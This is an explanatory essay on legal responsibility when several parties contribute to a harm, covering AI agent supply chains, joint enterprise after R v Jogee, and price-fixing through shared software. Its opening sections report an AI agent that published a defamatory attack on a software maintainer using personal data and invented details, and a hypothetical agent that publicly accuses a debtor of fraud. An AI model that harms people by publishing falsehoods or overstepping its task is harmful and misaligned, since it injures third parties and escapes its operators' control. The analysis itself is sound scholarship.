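# Attributing intent when several parties cause a harm without coordinating

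## How one harm can have several contributors and no one who intended it

Courts usually decide who is responsible for a harm by looking at what a person did and at their state of mind. This works badly when several parties contribute to a harm for their own reasons and none of them plans it or agrees on it with the others, as when several factories each discharge a little waste into the same river. Courts have handled such harms through separate doctrines from different fields of law: joint enterprise, conspiracy, contributory infringement, aiding and abetting, market-share liability and public nuisance. AI agents, which are models that plan steps and act through software tools to complete a task, raise the problem again because several parties are usually involved. One company trains the model, another may retrain it, a third runs the services it calls, and somebody else gives it the task.

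### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh had closed the agent's request to change the library's code because the project requires a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code. The post attributed the refusal to prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that it also used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as fact.

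The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog's follow-up post prints their account. They called the project a social experiment. The agent's task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator supervised it very little, and when it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not read the attack before it went up. Afterwards they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

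Other parties supplied everything else. The agent software was OpenClaw, a free program that had already spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no central actor could switch its agents off. The models came from several providers, and the operator rotated between them so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page lists the underlying model as unidentified. GitHub, the code-hosting site, hosted both the agent's code and its blog. It is also uncertain who wrote the agent's personality. OpenClaw stores it in a text file that the agent may edit, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added. The same file contained a crudely worded rule against being offensive.

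Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it and posed as an AI. Activity records in The Shamblog's post on the forensics partly support the first explanation, because the attack appeared eight hours into a continuous 59-hour run, at a pace no person could keep up. They are weaker evidence of who chose the attack, since the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the run. The operator's account is also impossible to verify.

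Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the incident as a test case for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In Yao's analysis, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knew they were giving the agent and on any signs of trouble they disregarded. The main liability may still fall on a developer or deployer whose system could publish damaging claims about a person without review.

### The four-party example

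The incident is a poor test of legal doctrine because so many of its facts are disputed. A hypothetical case with fixed facts is a better test.

A developer trains a language model and releases it with open weights, so anyone can download, run or alter it without the developer's involvement. A fine-tuner retrains the model for a particular purpose and makes it more persistent, so that it tries another route where the original would have stopped. A tool provider runs a service that lets agents publish posts on the open web. A user connects an agent built on the fine-tuned model to that service and asks it to recover an unpaid invoice. When polite reminders fail, the agent publishes a post that falsely accuses the debtor of fraud, alongside a copyrighted photograph that the photographer never licensed. Customers cancel their orders, and the debtor, the victim in this example, loses $100,000.

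None of the four wanted a false accusation, and none was practically certain that one would follow. Nobody read the post before it appeared. The developer and the fine-tuner have never heard of the user, and the four have no agreements with one another beyond standard licences and terms of service.

Several parties often contribute to a harm that none of them intended. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains that grew with little shared planning, in which model providers, intermediaries who fine-tune models, consumer-facing firms and users all shape the result. Each party sees only part of the chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers are aware of their models' limitations and known failures but not of how people will use the models. The firms that adapt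 a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable, although they work closest to where the harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults that a developer found months earlier.

Developers could reduce some of that ignorance by sharing what they know instead of keeping it confidential. But Reed and colleagues also point to risks that arise only when components interact and can't be seen until someone uses the system. The four-party example contains such a risk. The persistent model could have done little worse than send too many emails if it had no way to publish, and a model that gave up easily might not have published anything about the debtor.

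### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the body as a whole, and preferred to examine each person's own contribution and state of mind.

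Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisit all four for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). In an unusual case of blaming the computer, a comment from the agent's own account in the Shambaugh affair disputed the claim that "the operator is responsible", on the ground that the operator's corrective guidance had come only after the attack. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and gave it little weight.

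Thompson's many hands all belonged to one organisation. In the later *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with the duty to watch over an organisation's structure and correct it, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. A government or an oil company can do this, but nobody in the four-party example has the authority to appoint an overseer for the other three. The way the work is organised may even discourage anyone from trying. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus with engineers, which suggest that people who build modular systems accept responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

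A related problem, the responsibility gap, has more to do with lack of control than with the number of contributors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that a manufacturer cannot easily answer for a machine whose behaviour it could not foresee. Even a firm that built and ran everything itself could face a responsibility gap, whereas the problem of many hands requires several contributors. AI agents can present both problems at once.

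Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider it too quick to conclude that responsibility disappears in such cases, and they attribute that conclusion mainly to faulty method. Their caution seems right for the four-party example, because each party did something identifiable: one made the model persistent, another opened a publishing channel without checks, and the user left the agent unsupervised in a quarrel over money. Responsibility here looks fragmented rather than absent. Different parties may answer for different features of the outcome, and no single party's fault covers all of it.

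### Grades of fault

How responsible each party is depends first on its state of mind. Cooper and colleagues note that legal systems sort harmful acts into intentional, reckless and negligent ones. American criminal law, following the Model Penal Code of 1962, commonly divides intentional acts into those done with purpose and those done with knowledge, which makes four grades in all.

Purpose means wanting the result. A user who told the agent to destroy the debtor's reputation would have acted with purpose. Knowledge means being practically certain of the result, whether or not one wants it. The fine-tuner would have had knowledge if the model had made a false accusation in almost every debt-collection test and the fine-tuner had released it anyway because it collected debts well. Recklessness means consciously running a risk. The fine-tuner would have been reckless if it had read that the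 model made a false accusation in one test out of thirty and released it anyway. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it requires no awareness of the risk. A tool provider is negligent if it never considered that agents might post falsehoods about real people, when a careful provider would have done so and added a check.

A user's negligence may take forms that courts already know from employment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies two of them to people who delegate work to AI agents. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without reasonable care, for instance picking the most persistent model without finding out how it behaves when it is refused. Negligent supervision is failing to monitor the agent while it works. Gabison and Xian also describe strict product liability, under which the manufacturer's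 care is usually irrelevant, so a claim can succeed without any of the four grades.

On the facts given, nobody in the four-party example caused the harm purposely or knowingly. Whether each party was reckless or negligent depends on what that party had noticed. Much the same is true of the operator in the Shambaugh incident, if their account is true. In one version of events that Shambaugh considers likely, the operator wrote a combative personality file, and the attack was an unintended but predictable result of negligence or apathy.

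### Four questions to keep apart

A claim against any of the four parties involves four questions: whose act it was, what that party intended, whether that party caused the harm, and what share of the loss it owes. Arguments about AI tend not to separate these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is often confused with liability, the legal duty to compensate.

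A single party can have contributed to the harm without being the post's author or intending a falsehood. The agent is not a legal person, so a court looking for the post's author has to choose one of the four parties or none. The user is the most natural candidate, having set the task, but intended no falsehood. The developer's contribution was necessary to the harm, since the agent could not have existed without the model, but few people would call the post the developer's act.

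The standard test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened without the party's act. Thompson adds two qualifications. First, passing the test makes a party one cause among many, and does not show that it was the most important cause or must answer for the entire outcome. Second, an act can be a cause even if someone else's act would have led to the same harm. A developer may say that if it had not released its model, the fine-tuner would have used one of a dozen others. This is often true, but accepting it would excuse every developer, because each could point to the rest. Thompson therefore follows the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Under this rule, the excuse fails for officials and developers alike.

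### Intention under a description

What a party intended is easy to misjudge because a single act can be described in many ways, and a person may intend it under one description but not another. Elizabeth Anscombe's work made this point familiar in philosophy. In Donald Davidson's well-known example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. The person made one hand movement, which was intentional as flipping the switch but not as alerting the prowler.

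The user in the four-party example intentionally set an agent to recover a debt. The same act also set a false accusation in motion, and under that description it was unintentional. The fine-tuner intentionally made a model persistent, and in doing so helped make one that would turn to defamation when reminders failed. Each party can therefore truthfully say that it acted intentionally but did not intend the harm. Whether a party meets a legal rule's intent requirement can depend on which description of the act the rule uses. An operator who told an agent to blog frequently may come close to satisfying a rule that requires intent to publish, but would fall far short of one that requires intent to publish something false.

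Thompson accepts ignorance of a description as an excuse only where the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can lose this excuse without having foreseen a drilling crew's particular blunder; it is enough that mistakes of that kind were probable and the executive should have known it. Applied to the fine-tuner, the test would be whether a careful fine-tuner would expect a model trained never to give up to turn to improper pressure sooner or later, even if no one predicted this post about this debtor.

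How we describe a harm also affects whom we identify as its cause. Thompson observes that we may find no individual who caused the environmental harm from an oil spill, but that a failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well is easier to trace to someone. In the example, "the victim's loss of $100,000" has four contributors, but "the absence of any check before an agent's post went public" can be traced fairly directly to the tool provider and the user.

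### Acting together, in parallel and independently

Several people can contribute to one harm in different ways. They act together when each intends that they act jointly and fits their part to the others', as when two people carry a stolen piano downstairs. Yao, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, contrasts this with acting in parallel, where people do the same kind of thing at the same time but not together. Two creditors who each send an agent after the same debtor act in parallel, even if each knows about the other.

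The four-party example belongs in neither group because the parties act independently. They do different things at different times for unrelated ends, and the results combine. The developer may have finished its part a year before the user's invoice fell due.

The distinction matters because parties that act together can each be answerable for what the others did, whereas a party that merely contributed starts out answerable only for its own conduct. American tort law also covers some cases in between. As Yao summarises section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law, a person may be liable for acting in a common design with another, for knowingly giving substantial assistance to another's breach of duty, or for substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. In the four-party example, there is no common design, and knowing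 assistance is doubtful on the stated facts. The third ground requires no agreement, and a claimant could try it against the fine-tuner or the tool provider if that party owed the victim a duty.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a court has found all four parties liable and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, 30% to the fine-tuner, 20% to the developer and 10% to the tool provider. No formula produces these figures, and a jury could reasonably choose others. The loss cannot be divided the same way, because nobody can tell which cancelled orders were due to the model's persistence and which to the publishing service.

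Two rules for collecting the money can give very different results. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any one party pay the whole $100,000, and that party must then recover what it can from the others through a claim called contribution. If all four can pay, the choice of rule makes little difference to who bears the loss. The user ends up paying $40,000, the fine-tuner $30,000, the developer $20,000 and the tool provider $10,000.

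Now suppose the user has no money. For the table, we assume that under joint and several liability the court divides the user's share among the other three in proportion to their fault.

| | Fault share | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (cannot pay) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Fine-tuner | 30% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer | 20% | $20,000 | $33,333 |
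| Tool provider | 10% | $10,000 | $16,667 |
| Victim receives | | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Victim's remaining loss | | $40,000 | $0 |

If a court does not spread the missing share, whoever paid the victim bears it. Suppose the victim collects everything from the tool provider, which has a tenth of the fault. The tool provider can recover $30,000 from the fine-tuner and $20,000 from the developer, which leaves it $50,000 out of pocket.

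The argument for joint and several liability is that someone has to bear the user's unpaid $40,000, and it should be a party at fault rather than a victim who did nothing wrong. The argument against it is that the tool provider in effect becomes an insurer for users it has never met. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that actors are sometimes held accountable because they can afford to pay, not because they are directly responsible. Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of fault passes a threshold, often half. Nobody in this example passes it, so the victim would again recover only $60,000.

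Yao remarks that debates about AI have made little use of these rules because they lack a principled way to work out who contributed what. Without one, Yao argues, victims may go uncompensated or developers may face liability they cannot predict. Before any calculation, the parties also have to be identified, since a victim can no more collect from an unknown party than from a bankrupt one. The operator in the Shambaugh incident remained anonymous even after coming forward. If the fine-tuner in the four-party example had also released its model under a pseudonym, several liability would leave the victim with $30,000 of the $100,000.

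## Joint enterprise: R v Jogee

A criminal court has to decide whether each party is guilty, rather than divide a loss among them as a civil court would. It can convict someone of a crime that another person physically committed. Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, English courts may try and punish an accessory as a principal, so the lookout outside a bank is as guilty of the robbery as the person who takes the money. People often call this joint enterprise, although it is not a formal legal term.

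Joint enterprise is difficult to judge when one person goes beyond the plan, as when two people set out to steal and one of them kills. For about thirty years, English courts convicted the other thief of murder if he had foreseen that his companion might kill. In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016) ended that rule, holding for a unanimous UK Supreme Court that foreseeing someone else's crime cannot take the place of intending to help with it.

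### The rule in Chan Wing-Siu

Before the 1980s, courts asked what the parties had jointly intended. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one badly injured a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to convict the other man of the assault only if the pair had set out intending to resist capture with extreme violence.

*Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1984) changed the legal test for joint enterprise. Three men armed with knives went to a flat used by a prostitute. The prosecution said they planned to rob her husband, while the men said he owed one of them money. The husband died of stab wounds, and his wife suffered a knife wound to the head. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some overseas jurisdictions, upheld the men's murder convictions. It held that a person who joins one crime (crime A), foreseeing that a companion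 may commit another (crime B), is guilty of crime B if the companion commits it. He need not have intended crime B or thought it more likely than not. Professor John Smith later called this parasitic accessory liability, because guilt for the second crime depended on taking part in the first.

The House of Lords adopted the foresight rule in *R v Powell and R v English*, reported in 1999. English was 15 when he and another youth attacked a police sergeant with wooden posts. The other youth drew a knife and killed the sergeant. The Lords kept the rule but quashed English's conviction, because he might not have known about the knife and they considered its use fundamentally different from the use of a post.

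Lord Hutton acknowledged that the rule was odd, since a killer is guilty of murder only if he intends death or serious harm, whereas his companion could be guilty merely for foreseeing it. But he thought practical considerations outweighed the logic. He argued that the public needed protection from criminals who work in gangs, and that an accomplice to a bank robbery has time to think beforehand, unlike the robber who suddenly meets a guard. Lord Steyn added that joint crimes escalate easily and that requiring proof of intent would make accomplices much harder to convict. Lord Mustill agreed reluctantly, but would have preferred a lesser form of guilt for someone who foresaw the second crime without agreeing to it.

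### The appeals of Jogee and Ruddock

Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi spent the evening of 9 June 2011 drinking and taking drugs in Leicester. In the early hours they returned to Naomi Reid's house, though she had already asked Jogee to keep Hirsi away. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and confronted Reid's boyfriend, Paul Fyfe, in the hallway. Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to Fyfe. He also leaned through the doorway and threatened to smash the bottle over Fyfe's head. Hirsi then stabbed Fyfe to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

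The other appeal came from Jamaica. Police found a taxi driver, Pete Robinson, on a beach with his hands and feet tied and his throat cut. The prosecution said Ruddock and a man named Hudson had killed him while stealing his car. According to a police officer, Ruddock admitted tying Robinson up but said Hudson had used the knife. Ruddock told the court he had not been there and that the police had beaten him. The judge directed the jury that a common intention could include knowing of a real possibility that the other man had a particular intention and carrying on regardless.

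Both judges had applied *Chan Wing-Siu*, so the main question was whether that case was right. Hughes and Toulson concluded that it rested on a misreading of earlier law. The Privy Council had referred to only two English cases and had equated contemplating a crime with authorising it. But people can easily foresee that a friend may do something they have not authorised. Lord Hutton had later relied on a 1963 case, *R v Smith (Wesley)*, in which Smith knew that his companion carried a knife. But the jury had acquitted Smith of murder and convicted him of manslaughter, so the case was an authority against the foresight rule.

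Hughes and Toulson were also unconvinced by the policy arguments. They saw no objective evidence that the older law had failed to protect the public. Someone who joined an armed attack that ended in a death was already guilty of manslaughter, which carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Neither earlier court had explained why this was inadequate. Parliament had also distinguished foresight from intent in the Serious Crime Act 2007, which made it an offence to intentionally encourage or assist a crime. The Act provided that a person does not have that intention merely because the encouragement or assistance was foreseeable.

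Foresight therefore became evidence of an intention to assist or encourage, and a jury may find that evidence strong or weak. The practical difference can be small. The justices thought a properly directed jury could still have convicted Jogee of murder. They called the argument that he was not even guilty of manslaughter "hopeless". A jury convicted him of manslaughter at a retrial later in 2016.

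The ruling did not reopen old cases automatically. Prisoners convicted under the old rule whose deadline had passed needed exceptional leave to appeal, which requires showing "substantial injustice". Gerry (2026), who led Jogee's defence and campaigns for reform, writes in *A catalyst for injustice* that this barrier left all but one of them in prison.

### The present test

The prosecution must prove that the accused did something to assist or encourage the crime, but it need not prove that the accused agreed anything with the principal. Friendship with the principal or presence at the scene is not enough, though a jury may decide that someone's presence gave the principal support. The prosecution does not have to show that the help or encouragement made any difference, so a shout of encouragement can count even if the principal ignored it.

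The accused must also know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder broke price controls by selling a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. He took the extra money before instructing solicitors to handle the sale. Two of the solicitors did not know about the payment, so the court quashed their convictions for aiding him.

With that knowledge, the accused must intend to help or encourage the principal to commit the crime, acting with whatever intent the crime requires. Hughes and Toulson give the example of someone who encourages a friend to borrow a bicycle without the owner's permission. If the friend keeps it, he or she is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged the borrowing is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

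Intending to help with a crime is different from wanting it to happen. Hughes and Toulson illustrate this with a person who supplies a weapon to someone who has no lawful purpose in having it. The supplier intends to provide the means of committing a crime but does not care what the recipient does with the weapon, or even whether they use it. The supplier can still be guilty if the crime follows. Guilt here depends on the intention to help with crime, which is easy to infer because the recipient has no lawful use for the weapon. A shop that sells kitchen knives is in a different position, even if its manager knows that a few customers each year will misuse them.

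An intention can be conditional. Armed bank robbers probably hope that nobody resists, but a jury may find that they all intended to use the guns if somebody did. Many cases that once fell under the foresight rule now depend on whether the accused had a conditional intention. The jury considers whether the accused expressly or tacitly agreed to a plan that included crime B if the occasion arose, and can use what the accused foresaw as evidence of that agreement.

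The accused need not know exactly which crime the principal will commit. Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, and guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in the car planned a violent attack but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction in 1978 because the bombing was within the range of crimes he had meant to assist.

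Help can also stop having any effect before the crime takes place. In a 1672 case, a man set out with two highway robbers but left them at Hounslow, and the court did not treat him as an accomplice to the robbery they committed later that day, three miles away. In homicide cases, the accused is not responsible for the death if it was caused by the killer's "overwhelming supervening act", of a kind that nobody in the accused's position could have contemplated. A change of weapon will not usually qualify, because someone who thinks a companion is carrying an iron bar, when it is a knife, may still intend to help cause serious injury.

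An accused who did not intend to help cause death or serious harm can still be guilty of manslaughter. This applies to a person who joins a violent attack that escalates and ends in a death. It also applies to a person who assists any other unlawful act that causes a death, if all sober and reasonable people would recognise that the act carried a risk of some harm. Liability does not depend on what the accused personally foresaw.

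### Why Australia kept the foresight rule

Six months after *Jogee*, the High Court of Australia declined to follow it in *Miller v The Queen* (2016). According to the case summary, Miller, Smith and Presley were involved in an altercation in which a fourth man, Betts, stabbed someone to death. A jury convicted all four of murder. The prosecution relied partly on extended joint criminal enterprise, the Australian name for the foresight rule, which the High Court had adopted in *McAuliffe v The Queen* (1995). The court kept the rule but allowed the appeals of Miller, Smith and Presley because the lower appeal court had not properly reviewed the evidence against them, including evidence of their intoxication.

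The Australian justification rests on a different account of why a companion is guilty. According to Hughes and Toulson's summary of an earlier High Court decision, *Clayton v The Queen* (2006), an ordinary accessory is guilty for contributing to another person's crime, whereas members of a criminal enterprise are guilty because they embarked on it together. On that view, the law can consistently require a different state of mind from each. The majority in *Miller* also thought that legislatures should make any change, since they could reconsider the law of murder and complicity as a whole.

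Hughes and Toulson saw no need for a separate kind of liability and thought the ordinary rules for accessories should apply throughout. Justice Gageler, who dissented on this point in *Miller*, would have overruled *McAuliffe*. The University of Melbourne's *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)* gives the reasons, which were that the doctrine was "neither deeply entrenched nor widely enmeshed" in Australian law and that it led to over-criminalisation. Krebs, in *Accessory liability*, accuses the majority of persisting in error. A paper published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2018) reports that most commentators prefer the English position, and that the common-law rule applies only in New South Wales and South Australia.

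The Australian argument explains why it is seriously wrong to join an armed robbery knowing that a companion may kill, but it is less persuasive as a reason to call this murder when manslaughter is available.

### What happened to prosecutions after 2016

Tuv, Mills and Waller (2026), in *Joint Enterprise*, found no sustained reduction after *Jogee* in the number of people convicted for killings by others, although many campaigners had expected one. Their study for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British charity, used freedom of information requests to obtain Home Office records on homicide suspects and Crown Prosecution Service records on cases with several defendants. It focused on 2005 to 2024 and included two case studies.

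The number of secondary suspects prosecuted for murder and manslaughter stayed broadly stable after the ruling. Murder convictions of secondary suspects outnumbered manslaughter convictions in every year except 2016/17. Before 2016, secondary suspects who were prosecuted for murder and convicted of any offence were about as likely to be convicted of a lesser offence as of homicide. Afterwards, homicide convictions were clearly more common, although Tuv and colleagues doubt that *Jogee* caused this.

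Sentences became longer over a similar period. The share of secondary suspects convicted of manslaughter who received more than ten years in prison, excluding life sentences, rose from 7% in 2012 to 42% in 2022. Cases with three or more defendants rose from 18 in 1984 to 54 in 2024, or from about 3% of homicide cases to nearly 10%, but these figures come from single years sampled a decade apart, which may not be typical.

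These records can't measure the effect of *Jogee* directly. The Home Office labels one suspect in each case as the principal, normally the one with the most serious conviction or longest sentence, and everyone else as secondary. If three people stab a man together, two of them appear as secondary suspects even though all three are principals and the foresight rule never mattered to their guilt. Steady totals could therefore hide a fall in the cases that *Jogee* affected. They could equally mean that juries now infer intent from the same facts that used to prove foresight. Tuv and colleagues acknowledge the labelling problem but consider the figures the best available guide to trends.

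The records give more detail about who is prosecuted. In 2024, 310 of 1,589 homicide defendants were in cases with at least four defendants. Almost 60% of the 310 were under 25, and 27% were Black, compared with about 4% of the population. The records gave no ethnicity for nearly a third of the 310.

The Crown Prosecution Service has also begun to count joint enterprise cases directly. Its 2025–26 figures, as reported by the penal reform charity the Howard League, cover 188 homicide and attempted homicide cases with 538 defendants. Of these defendants, 17.7% were Black and almost one in five were children.

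### The "significant contribution" proposal

*Jogee* tightened the mental element but left the required act very broad. In *Rowe* (2021) and *Hussain* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that an accessory's contribution need not be measurable. A case study by Tuv and colleagues, based largely on a family's account, suggests that this lets prosecutors change their case about what a defendant contributed. Prosecutors first alleged that Ian (a pseudonym), aged 20, had assisted a fatal stabbing by distracting the victim's friends. When CCTV showed that the fatal blow came before Ian reached the fight, they argued instead that he had encouraged the attack. The jury acquitted him after he had spent six months in prison awaiting trial.

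The main reform proposal, a 2024 bill from the Labour MP Kim Johnson, would amend the 1861 Act so that an accessory is liable only for "making a significant contribution" to the crime. The proposal draws on work by the legal scholar Matthew Dyson, who argues that juries should have to decide whether the help or encouragement was substantial.

Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the government's response when Lord Garnier moved the same change in the House of Lords on 5 February 2026. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, asked whether keeping lookout, buying the weapon or shouting encouragement would count as significant. She argued that juries in neighbouring courtrooms might disagree on identical facts, which would make prosecutions for group violence almost impossible. Lord Marks replied that juries reach different verdicts on similar facts every day. Lord Garnier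 said that juries already manage comparable judgments about self-defence, and withdrew the amendment.

The minister's objection is weaker than it first appears, because juries already have to decide when standing nearby amounts to encouragement. Under a contribution test, they would at least have to consider how much the encouragement mattered. The test would still need examples or guidance, since reasonable people could disagree about how much the lookout contributed.

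Levitt also said that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, was doing some of the work. In June 2026, however, the Commission announced that its homicide consultation would make no proposals on the general rules of complicity, because those rules apply to every kind of crime. It did propose replacing murder and manslaughter with first-degree murder, second-degree murder and manslaughter, which could let courts distinguish some accessories from the person who killed.

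The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, consultation papers on defences and sentencing should follow in summer 2027. Summers (2026), in *Reform of the law of homicide*, does not expect final recommendations until 2028. In December 2026 the Westminster Commission on Joint Enterprise, an inquiry reporting to a parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice, called on Parliament to enact the significant contribution bill. Gerry assisted that inquiry as counsel and helped draft the bill.

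### Applying both rules to the four-party example

On its original facts, no one in the four-party example is an accessory under either rule. The old rule required a crime A, but recovering an unpaid invoice is lawful. The present rule requires an intention to help with a crime, and none of the parties had that intention.

The rules give different answers only if the facts change. Suppose the user decides to have the agent break into the debtor's email account, which is a crime. When this produces nothing useful, the user approves a series of posts that falsely accuse the debtor of fraud and amount to criminal harassment. The table shows whether each party would be guilty of the harassment.

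| Party | Changed facts | Old rule | Present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approves the posts, knowing that they are false | Guilty as principal | Guilty as principal |
| Fine-tuner | Joins the break-in, foreseeing that the user may turn to harassment | Guilty | Guilty only if the jury infers an intention to help with harassment |
| Tool provider | Agrees to store the stolen emails, with no thought of harassment | Not guilty | Not guilty |
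| Developer | Knows that some people use its model for harassment, but has no part in the break-in | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The old foresight rule applied to people who had joined a crime, so it would not cover a developer that released a general-purpose model and had no criminal plan with anyone. Bringing the rule back would make little difference to such a developer.

To convict the developer, fine-tuner or tool provider as an accessory to harassment, prosecutors would first have to identify a principal. The agent cannot be one, so the obvious candidate is the user. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, harassment of one person requires conduct on at least two occasions by someone who knows or ought to know that it amounts to harassment. The single post in the original example would probably not be enough. Even with several posts, a user who had not read them could argue that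 publishing them was not their own conduct.

Help would be the easier element to prove, because the agent needed the model, relied on its persistence and published through the tool provider's service. Each contribution might well count as significant too, so the proposed amendment would give the upstream parties little protection.

The parties' main protection is the mental element. Prosecutors would have to prove that each party knew the facts that made the conduct harassment and intended to assist it. A party would not need to know the debtor's name if it meant to help users harass people of that kind. Proving that a careful company ought to have seen the danger would not be enough. Hughes and Toulson hold that even where an offence requires no guilty mind from the principal, an accessory must intend to help with the prohibited act and know the relevant circumstances. Under the 1997 Act,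 courts judge a person who aids harassment partly by what was reasonably foreseeable at the time, but prosecutors must first prove the aiding.

Proving this against the developer would take evidence such as internal messages showing that it released the model in order to help harassers. Merely knowing that some users would misuse the model puts the developer in much the same position as the shop selling kitchen knives. The case against the tool provider is stronger once it learns what is happening. If the debtor complains and the provider deliberately helps the same agent publish more accusations, a jury could infer the necessary intent. A slow or careless response to the complaint would be much weaker evidence.

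The fine-tuner could come closest to the weapon supplier. If it sells the model to people who want to frighten debtors, and trains it to make public accusations whenever reminders fail, a jury could find a conditional intention to assist harassment, even though the fine-tuner may hope that every debtor pays after the first email. If the fine-tuner had only read that its model made a false accusation in one test out of thirty, it would have foreseen a risk, but foresight alone does not prove intent. The inference of intent would be stronger if the model made false accusations in almost every test. Prosecutors could also consider a separate offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which applies to a person who believes that a crime will be committed and that their act will assist it. That offence has a defence for people who acted reasonably.

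Lords Hughes and Toulson could abandon the foresight rule knowing that most companions in fatal attacks would still be guilty of manslaughter. Harassment has no equivalent lesser offence for a supplier who foresaw the harm but didn't intend to help. The debtor would usually have to rely on a civil claim, where aiding and abetting has a different test.

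## Conspiracy through shared software: the Las Vegas and Atlantic City hotel cases

Conspiracy requires two or more parties to have agreed to do something unlawful, whereas an accessory can be guilty without agreeing to anything with the principal. People who fix prices seldom write their agreement down, so courts often have to infer it from what the parties did. Inferring an agreement is hardest when the parties have dealt with a common supplier but never with one another.

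Two groups of hotel guests have brought such claims against casino-hotels that used the same vendor's pricing software. A US federal appeals court rejected the Las Vegas guests' claim in August 2025, and another allowed the Atlantic City guests' claim to continue in July 2026. Neither court decided whether any hotel had fixed prices.

### How courts infer an agreement

Both groups sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. All three require an agreement. Two hotels that agree to charge $200 a night break this law even if the price is reasonable, but not if each chooses that price independently. A firm that joins a price-fixing conspiracy can owe the victims three times their entire loss. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that the firm cannot make the other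 conspirators contribute.

Lawyers call an agreement between competitors horizontal, and one between a firm and its supplier or customer vertical. Courts treat horizontal price-fixing as unlawful per se, meaning they do not ask whether it did any harm. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The leading case on inferring a horizontal agreement is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that when they licensed their best films for showing after the first run, they require cinemas to charge at least 25 cents and not show the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. Nobody could show that they had discussed the letter with one another, but the Supreme Court upheld a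 finding that they had agreed.

Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business, but all of them could profit if they acted together. The terms also departed sharply from past practice, and the distributors did not call the executives who could have denied an agreement to testify. The Court added that competitors can form a conspiracy simply by accepting an invitation to join a common plan.

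Similar behaviour is not enough by itself to show a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new rivals. The Supreme Court held that their complaint should be dismissed, because each company had reasons of its own to behave that way. To make an agreement plausible, a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents, will produce evidence of one.

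Judges call the additional evidence "plus factors". In the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit listed three: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be against a firm's interests in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances. The first two prove little where there are only a few sellers. If a petrol station expects the one across the road to match any price cut quickly, it may keep its price high without agreeing to anything.

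### The hub, the spokes and the rim

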